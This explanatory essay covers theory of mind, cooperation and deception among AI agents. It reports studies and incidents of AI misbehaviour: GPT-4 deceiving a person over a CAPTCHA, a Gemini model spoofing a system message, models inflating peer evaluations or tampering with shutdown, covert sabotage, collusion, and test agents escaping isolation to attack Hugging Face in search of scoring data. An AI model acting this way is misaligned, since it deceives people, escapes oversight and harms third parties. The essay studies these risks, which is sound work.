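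Perspective-taking appears more useful in negotiation. In the sale described in the background section, from *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), perspective-taking helped people find a deal, while empathic concern made them do worse. The sale was of a petrol station, and no price alone suited both sides. But the seller wanted the money for a long sailing trip and would need work afterwards, and the buyer would need staff, so a lower price with the promise of a job would suit them both. Sympathy gives a buyer a reason to offer more money, but understanding the seller's plans can help the buyer find something that the seller values more and that costs little to provide.

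The two findings are compatible. The petrol station deal left both parties better off, and the obstacle was that neither knew what the other wanted. The same was true of the two researchers choosing a problem to work on. In the lake, every fish one crew catches is lost to the others, and knowing what the other captains want does not increase the number of fish.

A similar problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that extort cooperation from a partner. A version in the tournament run by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cooperates 85 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 50 per cent after the partner has exploited it, 35 per cent after it has exploited the partner, and never after mutual defection. With the payoffs used above, a partner who always cooperates averages 2.1 points per round and the extortionist averages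 3.6. A partner who always defects ends up with 1 point per round. The partner therefore does better by cooperating, even though the extortionist gets most of the benefit.

Press and Dyson thought that a player would use such a strategy if it had a theory of mind, meaning that it realised its behaviour could influence its opponent's strategy. This understanding does not help if both players have it. Kenney (2023), in *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School*, quotes a later comment by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin that each will at first try to extort the other, and both will earn little. The version above defects in the first round and never cooperates after mutual defection, so two copies of it would defect for ever and get 1 point each per round.

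Extortion works best against a single partner who doesn't notice it. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that extortionists win head-to-head contests but do poorly in large evolving populations. As extortionists spread, they have to play each other more often, so strategies that cooperate and forgive defection replace them. Whether understanding others leads to cooperation therefore depends on how many partners a player has and how they respond.

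### Language models in social dilemmas

Better reasoning can make a language model less cooperative, too. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do not. In one game, each player could keep its points or put them into a common pool, which the game doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20 per cent of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall.

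Reasoning about a game is different from understanding the other players. In a single round of a social dilemma, a model that reasons for longer is more likely to work out that keeping its points earns it more, whatever the others intend or do.

Newer models may defect even without reasoning at length. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player version of the common pool. In single rounds, recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Not all of this cooperation was goodwill, because in some cases the model identified one action as better but still chose at random to remain unpredictable.

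Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting. The results therefore show how these models behave when given a selfish goal, and they might behave differently for a user who wanted a considerate assistant.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The table shows how much of the possible benefit the models achieved, where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

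| Rule added to the game | All models equally common | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their recent moves shown | 32% | – |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves shown as well | 23% | – |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts for payments between players | 80% | 100% |

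Contracts and mediators did best at first, and neither requires a player to judge its partner's character. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so neither has to predict the other's choice.

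A mediator can achieve much the same result. It promises to cooperate on a player's behalf if the other player has also handed over the decision, and to defect otherwise. If both players use the mediator, each gets 2. If one refuses and defects, the mediator defects on behalf of the other, and the player who refused gets 1.

The rules that gave models a stranger's record to interpret were the least effective. Under these rules, the models' reasoning also mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies most often, in 58 per cent of decisions. The language models did slightly worse when they also had information about the stranger's earlier partners, although the difference was well within the margin of error. This information ought to help, since it can show whether a past defection was selfish or a fair response to a cheat, a distinction the Bayesian Reciprocator relies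 on. In a follow-up test with the prisoner's dilemma, the language models also tended to cooperate more when shown fewer past rounds. They did not seem to make good use of information that could have helped them understand their partners.

Prompting models to predict their partner's move raised several models' scores in Sohail's inspection game, but that game rewards outguessing an opponent. The same prompt should not make a selfish model cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. It is more likely to encourage cooperation in repeated play, if it leads the model to consider how the partner will respond to a defection.

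Messages about feelings have a different effect, because they may give a model a reason to help as well as information. In experiments by Cassel and colleagues, however, how often models offered comfort varied with their role as well as with the distress in the message. Overall, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an insulted subordinate in 43 per cent of cases, but supported a struggling peer in only 14 per cent. The situations differed in other ways too, so the role may not be the whole explanation. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel responsible for a subordinate in a way that a peer does not. If they are right, telling an assistant whom it is responsible for could affect its cooperation more than improving its ability to recognise distress would.

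## Deception, feigned emotion and harmful cooperation

Ana's son, who moved the leftovers to the freezer, may want to eat them himself. He knows she still believes they are in the fridge. A helpful robot needs the same knowledge to tell her where they are, but the son says nothing and lets her find an empty shelf. If he thinks she will try the freezer next, he can tell her that his sister finished them.

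To deceive someone is to give them a false belief on purpose, or to keep them in one. The robot and the son can both use the same calculation. Each estimates P(b | a), the probability that Ana will end up with belief b if they take action a, and chooses the action that maximises

Σ P(b | a) × V(b)

Here V(b) is how much the robot or the son values Ana holding belief b, and the sum runs over every belief she might form. The robot values the true belief most, while the son most values whichever belief lets him keep his dinner. A better model of Ana's mind helps both of them make better choices by their own values.

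In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) cites studies suggesting that people's ability to deceive relies on foreseeing and influencing what others think. She gives the example of GPT-4, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) by claiming to have a visual impairment. GPT-5 has since shown more skill at foreseeing and influencing what others think in the planning version of the false-belief test.

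An agent can also mislead people without modelling their minds. A moth with eye-like markings frightens birds without any idea of what they believe. An assistant that has learned to flatter users because they rewarded flattery may give them false beliefs without representing those beliefs. Withholding theory of mind from machines would therefore prevent only some deception, and would also remove the robot's ability to notice Ana's mistake.

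### Whether better theory of mind makes AI safer

Street sets out benefits and risks without reaching an overall verdict. The main benefit is that a model can infer what people want, which they rarely say exactly. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want an accountant, a completed form or an explanation of how tax works, and a model is more likely to do the right thing if it can tell which. A model that recognises a harmful purpose behind an innocent-sounding question can also refuse to answer it.

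A system that can tell what its user does not know can exploit that ignorance. Street cites evidence that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable, and so less able to check them. She also cites studies of school bullying in which ringleaders understood other people's minds better than their followers, their victims and the victims' defenders did.

Street also describes simulated negotiations by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents that reasoned about more levels of nested belief consistently outscored those that reasoned about fewer, up to a limit of five. Most people also reach their limit at about five. Street worries that a model able to go further could out-negotiate them in ways they could not follow, and that people without access to such a model would lose out to those with one.

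That risk depends on what the parties are negotiating about. If two people haggling over a price both get a better negotiator, the advantages roughly cancel out. In a deal like the petrol station sale, better negotiators on both sides could leave both parties better off. The clearest harm comes when only one side has the ability and the parties' interests conflict.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists invasion of privacy and collective misalignment among the risks, but also finds that the models' theory of mind is still limited and not robust. Even a limited ability may still help a fraudster, who can tolerate more errors than an assistant can. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 people may make a profit if the model reads only one in a hundred of them correctly. An assistant that misreads its owner one time in a hundred may take a complaint about her boss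 as an instruction to send a letter of resignation, to use Street's example.

But defenders need the same ability. A program that screens the lonely widower's messages has to recognise that a new friend who keeps mentioning hospital bills may be trying to make him believe something. If responsible developers kept theory of mind out of their products, they would weaken such defences, while criminals could still adapt an openly available model, which Street notes is getting cheaper to do. This is a good reason to build the ability into protective tools, but its overall effect on safety also depends on what goals the systems have and who controls them.

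### What feigned regret does to the evidence

A false expression of emotion can mislead, just as a false statement can. In the earlier example, regret after a defection raised the probability that a partner was prosocial from 0.20 to 0.67. The calculation assumed that prosocial partners show regret 80 per cent of the time and selfish ones 10 per cent.

Now suppose that some selfish partners who would otherwise have shown joy feign regret. If f is the share who do so, a selfish partner shows regret with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9f, and the likelihood ratio of regret becomes

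0.8 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

| Share who feign regret (f) | Chance that a selfish partner shows regret | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a regretful partner is prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 4.2 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 78% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

When about 78 per cent of selfish partners feign regret, selfish and prosocial partners show it equally often, so it carries no information. Above that level, regret is slight evidence that a partner is selfish. Even a few fakers make regret much less informative. When 10 per cent of selfish partners feign it, the probability that a partner who shows regret is prosocial falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

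If half of the joyful selfish partners feign regret, the chance that a partner who shows regret will cooperate in the next round also drops, from 60 to 36 per cent. That is hardly more than the 32 per cent you would expect without seeing the partner's face.

Feigning regret helps only as long as people respond to it. Suppose you give partners another chance only if the probability that they are prosocial is at least one-third. Selfish partners can then get another chance by feigning regret until a third of them are doing it. After that, showing regret stops working for everyone, including prosocial partners who mean it.

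### Friendly expressions and exploitative play

An observer who never suspects feigned regret can become more trusting with each betrayal. In the example, a defection is four times as likely from a selfish partner, but the regret that follows is eight times as likely from a prosocial one. Each defection followed by regret therefore doubles the observer's odds that the partner is prosocial, however many came before.

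The observer can avoid this by considering another type of partner, a faker, who is selfish and always feigns regret. The table compares two observers who start with a 0.50 probability that the partner is prosocial. The second divides the remaining 0.50 between a faker (0.05) and an ordinary selfish partner (0.45).

| Defections followed by regret | Probability of a prosocial partner, without considering fakers | Probability of a prosocial partner, considering fakers |
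|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The second observer forgives one defection and is not fooled after that. People seem to do something similar when they decide how to play. In de Melo and Terada's experiment, an extortionate partner's expressions had no effect on how much participants cooperated.

Expressions may have a more lasting effect on reputation. In the later experiment by de Melo, Terada and Santos, some partners played extortionately while showing cooperative expressions. Terada and colleagues reported that participants' ratings of their partner's reputation after 20 rounds varied with both its strategy and its expressions. A friendly face might therefore protect an exploiter's reputation even if it does not persuade victims to keep cooperating, though these findings come from separate experiments.

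The model that Terada and colleagues fitted to these data resembles the first observer because it treats every expression as sincere. It overestimated how trustworthy friendly extortionists were, and it rated generous partners as more selfish when they showed competitive expressions. A cooperative robot could lose trust in the same way if its designer made it smile at the wrong moments.

Accurate expressions can protect people. Terada and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people cooperated too much with artificial agents, but did so less when the agents' expressions matched the agents' actual preferences. Ana is better off if a robot that bargains hard for another firm looks pleased when it gains at her expense.

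### Signals that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that human emotions work as signals because they are hard to fake. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason to be honest even when nobody would find out. That makes them a valuable partner, as long as others can recognise them. Few people can blush at will, and many have trouble controlling the small facial movements that distinguish a felt expression from a posed one. Such a signal can work even if some people fake it, as long as few selfish people can.

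Software has no such difficulty, because a program can display regret regardless of what it will do next, and a written apology takes the same few words whether or not the sender means it. A developer can also change f from zero to 100 per cent in every copy of a product overnight, and users would have no warning that an expression they had learned to trust had lost its meaning.

A record of past conduct is harder to fake. If prosocial partners cooperate 80 per cent of the time and selfish ones 20 per cent, the odds that a partner is prosocial quadruple each time it cooperates. Two rounds of cooperation therefore raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80. A selfish agent can build the same record only by cooperating, which lowers its payoff by 2 points whenever its partner also cooperates. It may still cooperate while the stakes are low and defect once they are high. The agent must also be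 unable to edit the record, and a major update to the agent may make the record out of date.

Help that requires a sacrifice can distinguish selfish partners from cooperative ones more quickly. Suppose a partner has just defected and offers to give you some of their points before one last round. If you accept and cooperate, a selfish partner will defect again and get 5 points instead of 1, so they will offer at most 4 points for your cooperation. A partner who values your payoff as much as their own loses nothing by the transfer, because you gain every point they give up. An offer of 5 points therefore rules out a selfish partner. This works less well for an assistant that is spending its owner's money, since the payment may show what the owner authorised but little about how the assistant will behave.

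Verified identity connects an agent to its record and stops it from returning under a new name, though it does not show that the agent means well. Unverified names are risky because models act on them. Claude gave more money to agents labelled as Claude, whichever model was behind the label, so another model could have profited by using that name.

Models have already tried to impersonate a more trusted source. In the setting where two agents needed the same queue for computing time, Cassel and colleagues saw a Gemini model send a Kimi model a fake system message saying the simulation had ended and telling it to cancel its jobs. The recipients of such messages generally recognised that they came from the other agent. The sender was visible to them, however, and is harder to identify when a message arrives from an unknown address.

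A language model's internal activations may be the closest thing it has to an involuntary emotional signal such as a blush, since Claude's written reasoning could sound calm even when researchers had steered it towards desperation. But other parties to a negotiation usually cannot see these activations, and the emotion representations found so far are too short-lived to show how a model will behave in the future.

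### Emotional appeals

Terada and colleagues cite experiments on people in which anger prompted concessions in negotiations, disappointment or sadness brought help, and regret helped to repair a relationship. These effects give a negotiator a reason to fake an emotion, and a language model can write whichever appeal is most likely to work.

Such appeals can also deceive language models. Claude nearly always interrupted its own task to reply to a message of high distress that appeared to come from another agent but that Cassel and colleagues had scripted. A rival could send the same message to try to make Claude miss a deadline.

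That test was not a negotiation, and Claude might be more suspicious of an opponent who obviously stood to gain from its sympathy. Claude could also protect itself without ignoring distress by offering help that is useful mainly to an agent that really needs it. For example, if an agent says it is stuck on a proof, Claude could look at the proof. An agent that was only pretending would gain much less from this than from money or computing time, although it could still waste Claude's time.

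People are vulnerable to appeals from machines too, and the influence can build up slowly. Street describes how a system that seems empathic can lead users to disclose more about themselves and rely on it more. If they then spend less time with other people, they have fewer people to check its claims with or to warn them about it. A system with commercial goals would also have more information about these users than a salesperson does. Street presents this as a risk to investigate and recommends testing whether users do come to disclose too much and rely too heavily on the system.

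### Cooperation at others' expense

Cooperation can do harm even when every party is sincere, because what is better for the parties may be worse for everyone else. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by both refusing to confess to the police. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high cooperate at their customers' expense. This is called collusion, and agents can collude without caring about each other. The contracts that led selfish language models to cooperate in *CoopEval* could also help two shops' pricing programs keep a promise not to undercut each other.

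Collusion is a particular problem for AI oversight because developers often use one model to check another's work. Cassel and colleagues point out that this fails if the two models side with each other. They cite a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight advanced models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, for example by inflating its evaluation or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. They also cite an Anthropic report that groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, and sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted.

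### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents wrote in their reasoning and to each other. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

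Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally unsolvable. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the test was scored. METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
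| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were testing | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Taken at face value, they suggest that helping peers was a secondary reason for joining, and that about 60 of the agents joined mainly to understand the scoring program and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts.

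Even so, METR concludes that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". They freely shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some passed on what they had learned as their own runs were ending. METR noticed little free-riding and only a few explicit exchanges of favours. Some agents also ran experiments that could give the others useful information but put their own tasks at risk.

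These risky experiments are weaker evidence of concern than they first appear, because many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 of a pass to gain the group three, so it should volunteer if it gives each of the others a weight of more than about 0.007. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing would need a weight of about 0.17. (These numbers are invented.)

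The agents did weigh such drawbacks. One dropped an experiment after judging that the benefit to the others was too small to justify the risk to its own chance of passing. Another hesitated until a fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, and then wrote that fairness was a reason to go ahead.

The agents showed much less regard for people outside the group. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent did refuse to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another objected when an agent proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, and the proposer dropped the idea. METR's automated search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried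 to report or stop the group.

### Rival explanations of why the agents helped each other

The agents may have given weight to each other's success for its own sake. Cassel and colleagues mention another possibility, that each agent regarded the whole group as itself. An agent that gave up its own score would then have been serving its own interests, much as a chess player who sacrifices a pawn is still trying to win.

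Christopher King's *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* (2026) offers a different account, which Cassel and colleagues describe as an explanation based on commitments made in advance. To take an invented example, suppose 100 copies of a model each have a 10 per cent chance of passing alone. If five of them volunteer and fail, the chance for the other 95 rises to 30 per cent, and the average chance for all 100 is 28.5 per cent. A copy that doesn't yet know whether it will be one of the five therefore has a better chance of passing if all the copies follow a rule of volunteering when asked. Copies of the same model might also expect one another to decide in the same way.

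A commenter on King's post objected that the agents could not commit themselves and had no reason to expect further rounds, and used the word "permadeath" for what a volunteer might face. Once an agent learns that it is one of the five, volunteering can only hurt its own chances, so a selfish agent should break the rule. The commenter added that the distinction between selfishness and altruism blurs if the agents identify with the group.

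The behaviour could also be a habit from training, though it is puzzling that training based on rewards would produce agents that give up their own reward. In *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (2026), a writer using the name dactyl suggests that the agents learned the behaviour from being trained in groups. A commenter doubted this because companies typically reward a model for its own answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that training models to coordinate is useful but can generalise dangerously. If this explanation is right, an agent may help its peers out of habit, without any view about whether they benefit.

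Some of the disagreement comes from how people describe agents. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who criticised a popular account for describing agents as having "sacrificed themselves". It is more accurate to say that an agent ran an experiment that put its score at risk, and this wording leaves its motive open.

Further experiments could help separate these explanations. If the agents cared about others' success, they should also help agents of a different kind that have nothing to offer them. If they identified with the group or expected copies to decide alike, they should help less when they learn that the other agents are different models. Cassel and colleagues cite a study in which models were more likely to cooperate with models described to them as very similar to themselves. They also found that Claude and Gemini favour their own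 families, which is consistent with that result, although Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest. Training could have produced either pattern, so researchers would also have to compare models trained in groups with models trained alone.

### Whether concern between agents makes AI safer

Cassel and colleagues explain how concern between agents could make oversight harder. Developers monitor, correct and shut down AI systems to keep them safe, but a model might regard these measures as harming another model and try to prevent them. The researchers cite an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent. The experimenters had written the start of Gemini's response, expressing concern for the other model's welfare.

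Concern for each other might also make groups of agents safer. An agent that other agents treat well may behave more predictably. This fits the finding that steering Claude towards desperation made it more likely to cheat, although the experiment did not test whether kindness from another agent would calm it. Agents that care about each other may also be less likely to get into escalating conflicts, which can cause harm even when none has bad goals.

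In experiments by Cassel and colleagues, models' concern for other models generally did not interfere with important safety research. When users asked for an experiment with impossible tasks, models added protections for the AI system being tested in 43 per cent of cases if the user was just curious, but in 3 per cent if the aim was to measure cheating. The models almost never refused the experiments that the researchers judged most valuable for safety, and the researchers saw no covert sabotage. Cassel and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that concern for other models leads current models to collude.

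How a model weighs its concern for other agents against its concern for people may matter more than whether it has any concern for agents at all. Suppose a monitoring model finds that another agent has cheated. Reporting it is worth 1 to the monitor, costs the cheating agent 5 and saves their owner 20. If the monitor gives the agent's payoff a weight of w and the owner's a weight of v, reporting is better than staying silent by

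1 − 5w + 20v

When w is 0.5 and v is 0, the result is −1.5, so the monitor does not report the agent. Raising v to 0.1 brings the result to 0.5, and the monitor reports the agent even though the level of care, w, has not changed.

A monitor also needs a way to report what it finds. In the Hugging Face incident, few agents considered alerting a human, and some of those wrote that it was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A developer can make reporting part of every agent's task and provide a channel for it without first determining whether agents care about each other.
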